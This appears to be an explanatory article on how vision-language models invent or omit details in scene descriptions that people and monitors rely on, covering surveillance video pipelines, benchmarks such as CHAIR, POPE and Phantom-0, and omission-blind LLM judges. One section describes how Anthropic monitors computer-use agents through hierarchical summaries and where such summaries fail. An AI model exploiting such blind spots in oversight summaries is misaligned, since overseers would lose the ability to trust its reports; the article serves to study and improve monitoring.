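# Hallucinated and omitted details in AI-written scene descriptions used for oversight

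## How AI-written scene descriptions come to serve as evidence

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video, usually with some text, and produces text. Given a photograph, a minute of camera footage or a series of screenshots, it can write a scene description, which is a few sentences about what the material shows. People read text much faster than they watch video, and software can search and sort text, so people often use the description in place of the recording (the original footage, screenshots or logs). NVIDIA advertises that its template for developers, *Build a Video Search and Summarization (VSS) Agent*, can summarize long videos up to 100 times faster than manual review.

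At that point the description serves as evidence. A homeowner uses it to decide whether to call the police, and an analyst uses it to decide whether to open the footage. A company that lets an AI agent operate a computer may judge the agent's conduct from a written account of its clicks. Each of these readers is a monitor, meaning a person or model that reads evidence and decides whether something needs attention. They all depend on text that can include invented details or omit real ones.

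### How a model writes a description

VLMs generally have three parts (Guo, Lan and colleagues, *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2026). An encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector converts those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model, the same kind of system that runs a text chatbot, then writes the text. Language models process text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and the converted pieces of image count as tokens too. In one such model, described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), visual and textual tokens form a single stream, and the model generates only the textual ones.

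It generates them one at a time. *MultiToP* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in video models, gives the step as a formula:

yₜ ~ p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ for the text so far. The model uses these to assign a probability p to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

This procedure can produce words that have no basis in the image. Suppose the text so far is "The man carries the box to a". If the frames are sharp and show a doorway, the visual tokens should raise the probability of "doorway". If the frames are dark, or the man has left the picture, the formula still gives every word a probability, and "van" may rank highest because boxes and vans often appear together in training data. *MultiToP* places hallucination at this step, where probability goes to tokens that do not fit the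 video. The word "van" then becomes part of the input for the next word, so a detail about the van's colour can follow. In the finished text, "van" looks the same as a word that the pixels fully determine. Guo and colleagues identify random word selection as another cause of hallucination, so a second run on the same frames may give a different description.

### One clip, from camera to archive

In a hypothetical example, a camera above the back door of a shop records a sixty-second clip. At second 10 a woman in a red jacket sets a cardboard box down by the door and leaves. At second 34 a man in a grey coat walks up, tries the door handle for less than half a second, picks up the box and carries it out of view.

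Most of the information about a scene is already missing from the video. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, call a video "partial" and "lossy". It records only what was in front of the lens, and resolution and compression remove more, so different states of the world can produce the same footage. The clip does not show where the man went or whose box it was.

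The next step is frame sampling, which gives the model only some of the frames. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*. If the shop's camera records 30 frames per second, the model receives 60 of the minute's 1,800 frames. The man's hand is on the handle for less than half a second, so more likely than not, no sampled frame shows it. Each frame becomes 66 tokens at the low resolution setting and 258 otherwise, or roughly 4,000 or 15,500 tokens for the minute. Stronger compression reduces computation, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it can erase brief events and small objects, and no later stage can recover an event from a frame that the model never received. Google also warns that fast action may lose detail. Some newer Gemini models have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of the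 video to load and at what frame rate. This helps with long footage, but coverage then depends on how well the model predicts where to look.

NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Microservice*, the documentation of a working pipeline, describes software that cuts a video into chunks, processes them in parallel and has a VLM caption each one. With 15-second chunks, as in one of its examples, the woman in the shop clip falls in the first chunk and the man in the third, so the VLM would caption their falls separately. The operator also supplies a prompt, and one sample request sets the scenario to "law enforcement" and lists the events "pulling over", "arrest" and "chasing". Such a list steers the text towards what the operator cares about. Because the prompt influences every word the model writes, it could also make the model more likely to report a listed event that didn't happen, and to leave out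 an unlisted one that did, such as a hand on a door handle.

A misreading at this stage can spread. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a study of human corrections to AI video captions, describes a 9.4-second product clip captioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model misread the camera's movement, so it described small spheres that only appeared to drift outwards as rolling towards the viewer. The error recurred in every time window that depended on that reading.

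A second language model then condenses the captions into a summary without access to the frames. Suppose the caption for the first chunk is "a person leaves a box by the door" and the caption for the third, which shows a different person, is "a person picks up a box". Both captions are correct, but a natural summary is "a person leaves a box and later comes back for it", which wrongly treats the two people as one.

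The next step is to judge the scene, often from the text alone. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) presents a method for finding unusual events in surveillance video. A VLM captions selected frames, and a language model turns each caption into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Unselected frames get a frame-level score of 0, the same as a perfectly normal frame. The pipeline in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) passes the description to a classifier, which has a fixed list of incident types and picks the one that the text most strongly implies.

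Some monitoring systems let reviewers check summaries against the original record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic watches for misuse of models that operate computers. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, and a reviewer who finds the result worrying opens the interactions it cites plus a random sample. Staff also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)'s interaction summaries with the originals for a diversified sample of computer-use sessions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for a decision about harm. Those figures cover only the summaries of individual interactions. The team found the summaries of summaries, which draw broader inferences, harder to evaluate.

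Last, the system stores the text. NVIDIA's software keeps captions and events in a database so that AI agents can later answer questions about what a camera recorded. Somebody may ask months later whether anyone tried the back door in March, and if the shop has deleted the footage by then, only the captions are left to search.

### Hallucination, omission and misattribution

Suppose the stored description of the shop clip reads: "A woman in a red jacket leaves a box by the door. A man in a grey coat picks it up and loads it into a white van."

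The van is a hallucination, a statement in a description that the recording does not support. The missing door handle is an omission, a relevant detail that the recording shows and the description leaves out. Omissions are limited to relevant details because no description lists everything. A description can leave out the colour of paint, for example, but should include an attempt to open a locked door.

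If the text instead described the woman coming back to carry the box away, that would be a misattribution, in which a real event is assigned to the wrong person or the wrong time. The audit in *NextMe-800* (2026), a dataset of first-person video, found a real example in which a caption attributed the voice of a phone's navigation app to a companion walking nearby. Vague wording causes a related problem. *Instance-Aligned Captions for Explainable Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that when several people in a scene fit the description, nobody can verify which of them it refers to.

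A misattributed statement also lacks support, strictly speaking, but researchers don't all classify it as a hallucination. *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), a test of video understanding, classifies a real event placed at the wrong timestamp as an ordering error, separate from invention. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) treats wrong actions, wrong participants and reversed sequences as separate errors. The grading instructions in *NOAH* (2025), by contrast, count an event as hallucinated if the description gives it a different participant. A published hallucination rate may therefore include many events that did take place.

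*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the source supports a statement, from factuality, which is whether the statement is true. It also divides unfaithful text into statements that contradict the source and statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The clip contradicts "the woman carries the box away". It neither confirms nor refutes the van, which may well have stood around the corner, in which case the sentence is unsupported but true. A description can also be supported but false, for example if it copies the time from the screen and the camera's clock is an hour slow. "The man steals the box" goes beyond the footage in another way, because a picture of someone taking a box does not show who owns it.

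Researchers who grade descriptions nearly always test whether the recording supports them, since they have the recording and were not at the scene. The homeowner and the court want to know what happened there, and even a description that the recording fully supports leaves out whatever the camera missed.

### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips from the shop's camera, 50 show somebody trying the door handle. A checker watches every clip and notes whether its description includes that event.

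| | Recording shows the event | Recording does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description includes the event | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Description lacks the event | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of events in the descriptions that the recordings support (40 of 60, or 67%). The other 20 are hallucinations. Recall is the share of events in the recordings that the descriptions include (40 of 50, or 80%). The other 10 are omissions. The false-positive rate is the share of clips without the event whose descriptions include it anyway (20 of 950, or 2.1%).

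A shopkeeper who receives these 60 alerts will find that one in three is wrong, although the vendor could truthfully quote a false-positive rate of 2.1%. The gap is wider for rarer events. If only 5 clips in 1,000 showed the event, the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 4 correct alerts and 21 wrong ones, a precision of 16%.

Recall alone can be just as misleading. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models to list the lines missing from a document, and noted that a model could reach perfect recall by copying out the whole original. They scored answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and falls when either is low. The F1 for the table above is 73%.

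Free text raises a further difficulty because nobody can count the events that did not happen and that a description correctly left out. Without that count, the 930 above, the false-positive rate cannot be calculated. A study of open-ended descriptions can still measure the share of reported events that lack support. This unsupported-event rate is 100% minus precision, or 33% here, and it does not measure omissions.

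### Reading the text without the recording

If the model writes the same two sentences for a clip in which the man tries the handle and a clip in which he does not, a monitor who reads only those sentences has to reach the same verdict on both. The same is true if one clip shows a van and the other does not, but the descriptions are identical. A careful reader may catch a description that contradicts itself or contains something absurd, but Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text is fluent and seems grounded in its source, which makes it hard to spot at first glance.

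Once a checker has the recording, a hallucination becomes easier to find than an omission. To check the van, they can go to the seconds where it should appear. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so someone has to watch the whole minute, decide what mattered and compare that with the text. The number of omissions found depends on how closely people look. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, annotators recorded an important omission in 131 of 1,144 AI-written captions (11.5%) when they reviewed the overviews, and in 205 (17.9%) when they went through the clips window by window.

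Psychologists know that people have trouble noticing what is missing. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, the senses never register an absence directly, so a person has to infer it from what they would have expected to notice. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) call the tendency to overlook missing information, even when it is important, "omission neglect".

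Language models show a similar gap, and sometimes a wider one. Fu and colleagues gave 14 models a complete document and a copy missing about a tenth of its elements, and asked them to identify what had been removed. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. Three of the models also searched for inserted lines, scoring at least 86.2% on code changes and about 99.5% on poems. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores themselves are out of date.

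Newer evidence comes from medicine, where AI tools draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges, which are models that label a text as sound or flawed. Each judge had the full transcript and scored a flawed note and an intact version of it. It succeeded if it gave the flawed note the lower score, so chance performance is 0.5. Eight prompt designs on one GPT-family model, run without extended reasoning, reached 0.79 to 0.94 on 202 pairs with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on 293 pairs with an omission. One design flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 31.8% of the clean notes. A Gemini-family judge showed the same asymmetry between omissions and other errors. Human reviewers may not show it. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught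 omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. Both methods still missed most omissions, and both require the transcript. A monitor who has only the description of the shop clip can't make such a list, so nothing would lead them to ask about the door handle.

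## Invented objects in photo captions

Descriptions of photographs are the easiest to check, because people can list the objects in a photograph beforehand and compare any caption with the list. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, did this with COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object, including people, dogs, benches and cell phones. Researchers still use their measure of invented objects. The captions suggested that models invent objects because they tend to name what usually belongs in a scene, even when the photograph doesn't contain it.

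### Scoring captions with CHAIR

The measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Software turns a caption's plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 objects. "Player" counts as a person, for example, and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or if any of the people who wrote reference captions for the photograph mentioned it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the annotators had marked dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the caption writers often left out things that were plainly there.

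CHAIR comes in two forms, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One of the photographs shows a woman using her phone. A captioning model called Neural Baby Talk described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. The caption mentions three of the 80 objects (a person, a cell phone and a bench), and the bench is absent from the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, or 33%. CHAIRᵢ is 100% minus precision, counting objects instead of events. CHAIRₛ is 1/1, or 100%, because the only caption contains a hallucination. A second model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scores zero on both.

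At the time, researchers mostly judged captions by how closely their wording matched that of captions written by people. On CIDEr, a popular score of this kind, the caption with the invented bench got 0.87 and the correct one got 0.54.

The same conflict appeared across 5,000 test photographs. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object. Models with better CIDEr scores generally hallucinated less, but hallucination often rose when developers trained models directly to raise that score. With this training, a model called TopDown improved its CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Another model was trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. Its CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3 and its hallucination rate from 10.7% to 8.2%. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest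 that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly. These were small models trained on COCO itself, so the rates are now of historical interest, but the finding that a general quality score can improve while hallucination gets worse still matters to anyone choosing a model by its benchmark scores.

CHAIR counts only invented objects that are on its list of 80, so it catches an invented knife but not an invented crowbar. It ignores errors in colour, number and action. It also ignores omissions, so a model can get a perfect score by writing very little. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attributes and relations and added a coverage score, which measures how much of the annotated content a description includes. Some of the ten models it tested were accurate but covered little. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, covered more than the others but was relatively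 inaccurate.

### Objects that usually appear together

The 2018 models invented dining tables most often, frequently after the word "sitting". They also invented laptops in captions for photographs of cats and chairs in captions for photographs of dogs. Such errors suggest a co-occurrence prior, a model's learned expectation that certain objects, actions and places appear together.

The proposed mechanism is the same as for the invented van in the shop clip. Some objects often appear together in training data, such as a laptop with a mouse and keyboard, so a model may write "mouse" for a photograph of a laptop with no mouse unless the visual evidence against it is strong enough.

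In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in four early VLMs. The ten most frequent of COCO's 80 object categories made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image. In photographs that contained a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with one made up 56% to 66%. These figures are correlations, and they don't separate overall frequency from co-occurrence, since an object like a chair is common both in general and around tables.

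To test the idea more directly, Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" For each of 500 COCO photographs it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent. There are three versions, which differ only in how they pick the absent objects:

- Random: any objects that are not in the photograph.
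- Popular: the most frequent objects in the whole collection that are not in the photograph.
- Adversarial: absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones that are in the photograph.

The best of the five models, InstructBLIP, wrongly answered "yes" to about 16% of questions about absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version (calculated from the published scores, with 1,500 such questions per version). Popularity alone accounts for much of the increase. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.8% in the random version to 68.3% in the popular version, then only to 66.6% in the adversarial one. The other three models answered "yes" to at least 95% of all questions, so their accuracy of around 50% mostly reflects their tendency to answer "yes".

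POPE and CHAIR rates are not interchangeable. When Li and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for short captions, only 3.7% contained a hallucinated object, but the model said yes to 45% of POPE's questions about plausible but absent objects. POPE's questions name the object, so the model doesn't have to come up with it as it does when writing a caption.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed a number for how strongly the objects in a description belong together, the CoScore:

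CoScore(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |S(oᵢ) ∩ S(oⱼ)| ÷ (|S(oᵢ)| + |S(oⱼ)|)

Here s is a description, oᵢ runs over its hallucinated objects, and oⱼ runs over all the other objects it mentions. S(o) is the set of descriptions in the data that mention object o, and vertical bars denote the size of a set. Suppose 300 descriptions mention a table, 200 mention a chair and 150 mention both. If a model invents a chair next to a real table, that pair adds 150 ÷ (300 + 200), or 0.3. Two objects that always appear together would add 0.5, the maximum.

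Descriptions with hallucinations tended to have higher CoScores than descriptions without them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Taken literally, the formula gives zero to any description without a hallucinated object because its first sum is empty, so the two groups would differ by definition. The score also grows with the number of objects mentioned, and longer descriptions give a model more chances to make a mistake. Even with a better formula, the comparison would show only a correlation.

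An experiment that changed the training data provides better causal evidence. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) broke up the usual combinations of objects by swapping objects in training captions, so that "a person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog". To make the swaps possible, they also gave the models a list of labels for the objects in each photograph and changed the labels to match the altered captions.

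Adding the labels alone cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.1% to 6.4% in one model and from 9.1% to 7.1% in another. The most effective swapping method cut it further, to 5.9% and 6.2%. In the example from the paper's title, the original models described a man on a beach with a surfboard or a frisbee, and one of the retrained models correctly described him with a clock.

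Changing co-occurrence in the training data changes hallucination, but the added gain was under one percentage point in both models. It was only 0.1 points in a version of the first model trained for CIDEr. The experiment is also imperfect because the models with swapped captions received extra training and learned to rely more on the labels and less on the picture. Biten and colleagues attribute most of the remaining hallucination to faulty visual features.

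### When an expectation outweighs the picture

A small calculation shows how a prior could lead a model to invent one object and omit another. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an object is present equal the odds before looking multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × evidence ratio

Suppose a photograph shows a dining table but no chair, and 80% of photographs with dining tables also show a chair. The prior odds of a chair are 4 to 1. If the visual evidence favours absence by 3 to 1, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of about 57%. A model that names every object with a probability above 50% would write "chair".

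Suppose a photograph shows a beach with a clock on it. The prior probability of a clock on a beach is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the visual evidence favours the clock by 10 to 1. The posterior odds are 10 to 19, or about 34%, so the same model leaves out the clock. To get both objects right, it would need evidence stronger than 4 to 1 against the chair and 19 to 1 for the clock.

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation models the error rather than the network's algorithm. A VLM doesn't store a prior and an evidence ratio and multiply them. When it picks the next token, it weighs "chair" against every other word, so "chair" doesn't need a probability above 50%.

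The example also shows why training might favour such a habit. If the 80% is accurate, naming the chair is right 57% of the time, so leaving it out would be wrong more often than naming it. A prior improves accuracy on ordinary scenes but causes errors on unusual ones, which a monitor most needs to know about.

### Relations and actions

Monitors usually care more about what people did than about which objects were nearby. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, extended the co-occurrence account to relations between objects, including actions. Their test, R-Bench, has 11,651 hand-filtered yes-or-no questions. It uses photographs from outside COCO to avoid testing models on images from their training data.

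A model can report an action that isn't happening because that action often occurs with another action, a certain kind of subject, or an object. For example, when the model LLaVA was shown a photograph of a person holding a hair dryer without using it, it answered that she was drying her hair. When asked about the "soccer player" in a picture of a cat in a soccer uniform, LLaVA said that the player was kicking the ball, but it answered correctly when the question called the animal a cat. In the case of objects, a model may see a person walking beside a bicycle and report that they are riding it.

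All four models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on relations than on objects. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.2% of relation questions and 78.3% of comparable object questions correctly, while Qwen-VL scored 79.2% and 86.6%. The researchers point to the training captions, which average 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words. In the examples they plotted, relations that often occur together were also more likely to be hallucinated. Both observations are correlational, and the models are from 2023.

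Suppose a security photograph shows a man holding a crowbar near a door. The caption "A man forces a door with a crowbar" names only objects in the picture, so a check of objects alone would miss the invented action. Video adds a related problem, the narrative prior, which is a tendency to favor a coherent story over events that do not fit it.

### Weak vision, long captions and training for detail

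Besides co-occurrence, weak visual processing could explain invented objects. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by removing parts of TopDown one at a time. In their own version of the full model, 10.8% of captions named an absent object. The rate was 14.2% without the mechanism that focuses on particular regions of the image, and it rose to 25.7% when they also removed the features that record what is where in the image. Because they changed the visual input while holding much else fixed, this is causal evidence that weak visual processing increases hallucination, at least in a 2018 model.

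Weak vision and a strong prior can also combine to produce an invented object. In the odds calculation, a blurry view of the empty space beside the table might weaken the evidence against the chair from 10:1 to 3:1. The same prior would then outweigh the evidence, and the model would report a chair.

Another explanation is that, as models write, they rely less on the image and more on the text they have already written. In the 2018 captions, invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of nine. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in the much longer descriptions of later models, and that hallucinated objects were more often ones the model had given a low probability. But position alone is weak evidence, because descriptions tend to begin with large, obvious things and get to small, doubtful ones later, so the later objects may simply be harder to see.

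Rohrbach and colleagues tested this more directly by blocking a model from naming any COCO object that was absent from the photograph, then comparing the results with its normal captions. After a hallucinated word, the rest of the caption differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions one hallucinated object led to another, such as a "dog" followed by a "frisbee". Earlier words therefore influence later ones, although the 47.3% includes every kind of change, not just new hallucinations.

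Longer captions are also more likely to contain a hallucination simply because they mention more objects. If each object has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 14% of captions with three objects will contain a hallucination, as will 46% of captions with twelve. CHAIRₛ therefore rises even if the model is equally reliable about each object. The rate per object can rise too. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRₛ from 32.7% to 62.7% and CHAIRᵢ from 10.5% to 18.8%. The change of prompt caused these increases in hallucination, but it altered the style as well as the length. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also reports more object hallucination in longer captions, so the pattern persists. An operator who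 asks for as much detail as possible should expect more invented details.

Training can encourage that detail. Li and colleagues noticed that InstructBLIP, which learned from relatively short texts in public datasets, hallucinated much less than models trained on long descriptions generated by a language model. Those descriptions could contain hallucinations, which the VLM would learn to imitate. But the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The CIDEr experiments are stronger evidence that the training objective matters, because they compare the same architecture under two objectives. However, they show the effect of rewarding similarity to human captions, which is not quite the same as rewarding detail.

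### What wrong labels did to POPE scores

All these measurements depend on the photographs being labelled correctly. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already corrected some POPE labels, including a plate labelled as a bowl. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, then had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" answers in the original labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, scooters had counted as motorcycles and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background or some other barely visible object.

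Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The ranking by F1, averaged over the three versions, changed considerably. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, even though its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%. The larger InternVL2.5-78B moved up from twelfth, with 88.7%, to second, with 94.1%.

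The larger model says "yes" less often, which counted against it under the old labels. It appeared to miss 254 of 1,500 objects with those labels, but only 78 of about 1,180 with the new ones. Many of its apparent omissions were objects that were not there or that people could not agree on. Someone who chose a model by the old ranking could have picked the one more likely to report absent objects.

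The relabelling also affects the evidence for co-occurrence. Objects that usually appear together are often both in the image, so an object labelled "absent" in the adversarial version is more likely to be mislabelled. In that version, 2.2% of the "no" labels were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% in the random version, so some answers that had counted as hallucinations were correct.

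| Wrongly said "yes" to an absent object | Random, old labels | Random, new labels | Adversarial, old labels | Adversarial, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 6.9% | 24.1% | 21.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

These rates are calculated from the published counts, each over 1,497 to 1,615 absent-object questions. The difference between random and adversarial objects is smaller after the correction but remains. Part of the rise in the random columns comes from questions whose labelled answer changed from "yes" to "no", such as the ones about scooters. These questions ask about lookalikes, which are harder than objects picked at random.

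### Results from 2025 and 2026

Even with correct labels, POPE no longer distinguishes well between good models. Many of the models tested in RePOPE are right about more than 90% of the objects that are present and more than 90% of those that are absent. Newer tests are harder and are designed to distinguish between the causes of errors.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked five open-weight models four questions about each photograph. For a baseball scene, three of the questions were about a bat, which was there; a statue, which was absent and out of place; and a baseball cap, which was absent but plausible. The fourth assumed the cap was there and asked what logo was on it, so the model had to reject that assumption to answer correctly. The table gives the share of correct answers on 3,000 COCO photographs.

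| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Question assumes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these models' vision is adequate and that most of the errors come from expectations, especially those set by the prompt. The last column supports the point about prompts, since accuracy drops sharply when the question presupposes the missing object, even though the photograph and the object stay the same.

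The case for co-occurrence is less certain, because plausible objects could also be visually harder to rule out. It is easy to see that a baseball field has no statue, but ruling out a cap may mean telling it apart from a batter's helmet. The researchers used two AI models to check that objects were absent, and RePOPE shows that labels are least reliable for plausible objects.

The result about presuppositions is more worrying for oversight, because an operator who asks "What is the man carrying?" has already told the model that the man is carrying something. In the extreme case, models describe images they never received.

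Removing an object from a real photograph gives a more controlled test, because the rest of the scene stays almost the same. *HII-DPO* (2026) removes prominent objects, asks models to describe the picture, and reports that the remaining scene can lead them to mention the missing objects. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of two objects that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, from each of 1,595 photographs and asked 19,140 questions about the missing objects. Without step-by-step reasoning, nine Qwen and InternVL models answered 38.6% to 64.5% correctly. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, scored 48.0%, below the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 55.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' scores.

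These scores show that newer models of this type still make the error when a test is designed to provoke it, but they do not measure how often it occurs in captions. Many of the questions are leading, and some begin by reminding the model that skateboards typically have four wheels, so the scores reflect the wording as well as the scene. Editing an image can also leave traces that confuse a model.

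*Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models, which answered an average of 36.1% of its questions correctly. Two leading closed models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, answered 64.4% and 63.1% correctly. But the questions concern several images at once, so the scores don't measure how often a caption of one photograph will contain an invented object.

An operator who needs that rate for a current model would do best to measure it. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) describes the usual CHAIR procedure, which gives the model 500 labelled COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail". Pictures from the operator's own cameras would be a better test, because many models were trained on COCO captions and because the operator could label the objects that matter at that site,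 such as crowbars.

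## Descriptions of images the model never received

A question can lead a model to describe a baseball cap that isn't in a photograph, or even a photograph it never received. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models about pictures without attaching any, and most of the answers gave no sign that the pictures were missing. The researchers call this a mirage rather than a hallucination because the model invents the whole picture, not just a detail in it.

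### Phantom-0

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, crowds, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The researchers sent each question as plain text with no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to a few that could have been read as general knowledge questions, such as one about the phase of the moon. The 2025 models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

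GPT-5 then checked, from the text alone, whether each answer mentioned a missing image, asked for an image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of answers that did none of these, averaged more than 60% across the categories. GPT-5 did not check whether an answer described anything visual, so a confident answer from general knowledge would also have counted as a mirage.

Adding a common instruction, that the model was a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data", raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Adding a line that announced an attachment, such as "Number of attachments: 1", also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chatbot apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. But when the prompt included a line announcing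 an attachment, the apps did about as badly. Monitoring software normally uses the API, and its prompt template may include a line announcing frames even when none arrive.

### Invented plates and diagnoses

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

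Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt referred to one attachment and requested a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to name a disease. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a missing chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality.

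Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that the skew comes from the training images. People tend to collect and publish pictures that show something noteworthy, so the most likely picture for a medical question shows a disease. Surveillance clips in training data may be similarly skewed towards break-ins and fights, but neither study tested this.

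In the shop example, suppose the camera fails and the frames for seconds 30 to 45 arrive black. A model that receives them with the prompt "Describe what the person at the door does" may write that a man knocks and waits, and that sentence would reach the summary and the archive like any other caption. Phantom-0 did not test cases where only a few frames are missing and the model still has the neighbouring ones. It also did not test neutral requests to caption a clip, so its rates do not estimate how often a captioning system will invent a scene.

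### Benchmark scores without the images

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six public benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy with its normal score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The published counts for three of the models on three benchmarks give somewhat lower ratios, from 47% to 75%. The table shows accuracy without and with images, calculated from those counts and the published scores.

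| Model | MMMU-Pro, academic subjects (1,730 questions) | MicroVQA, microscopy (1,042) | MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% / 76.0% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% |
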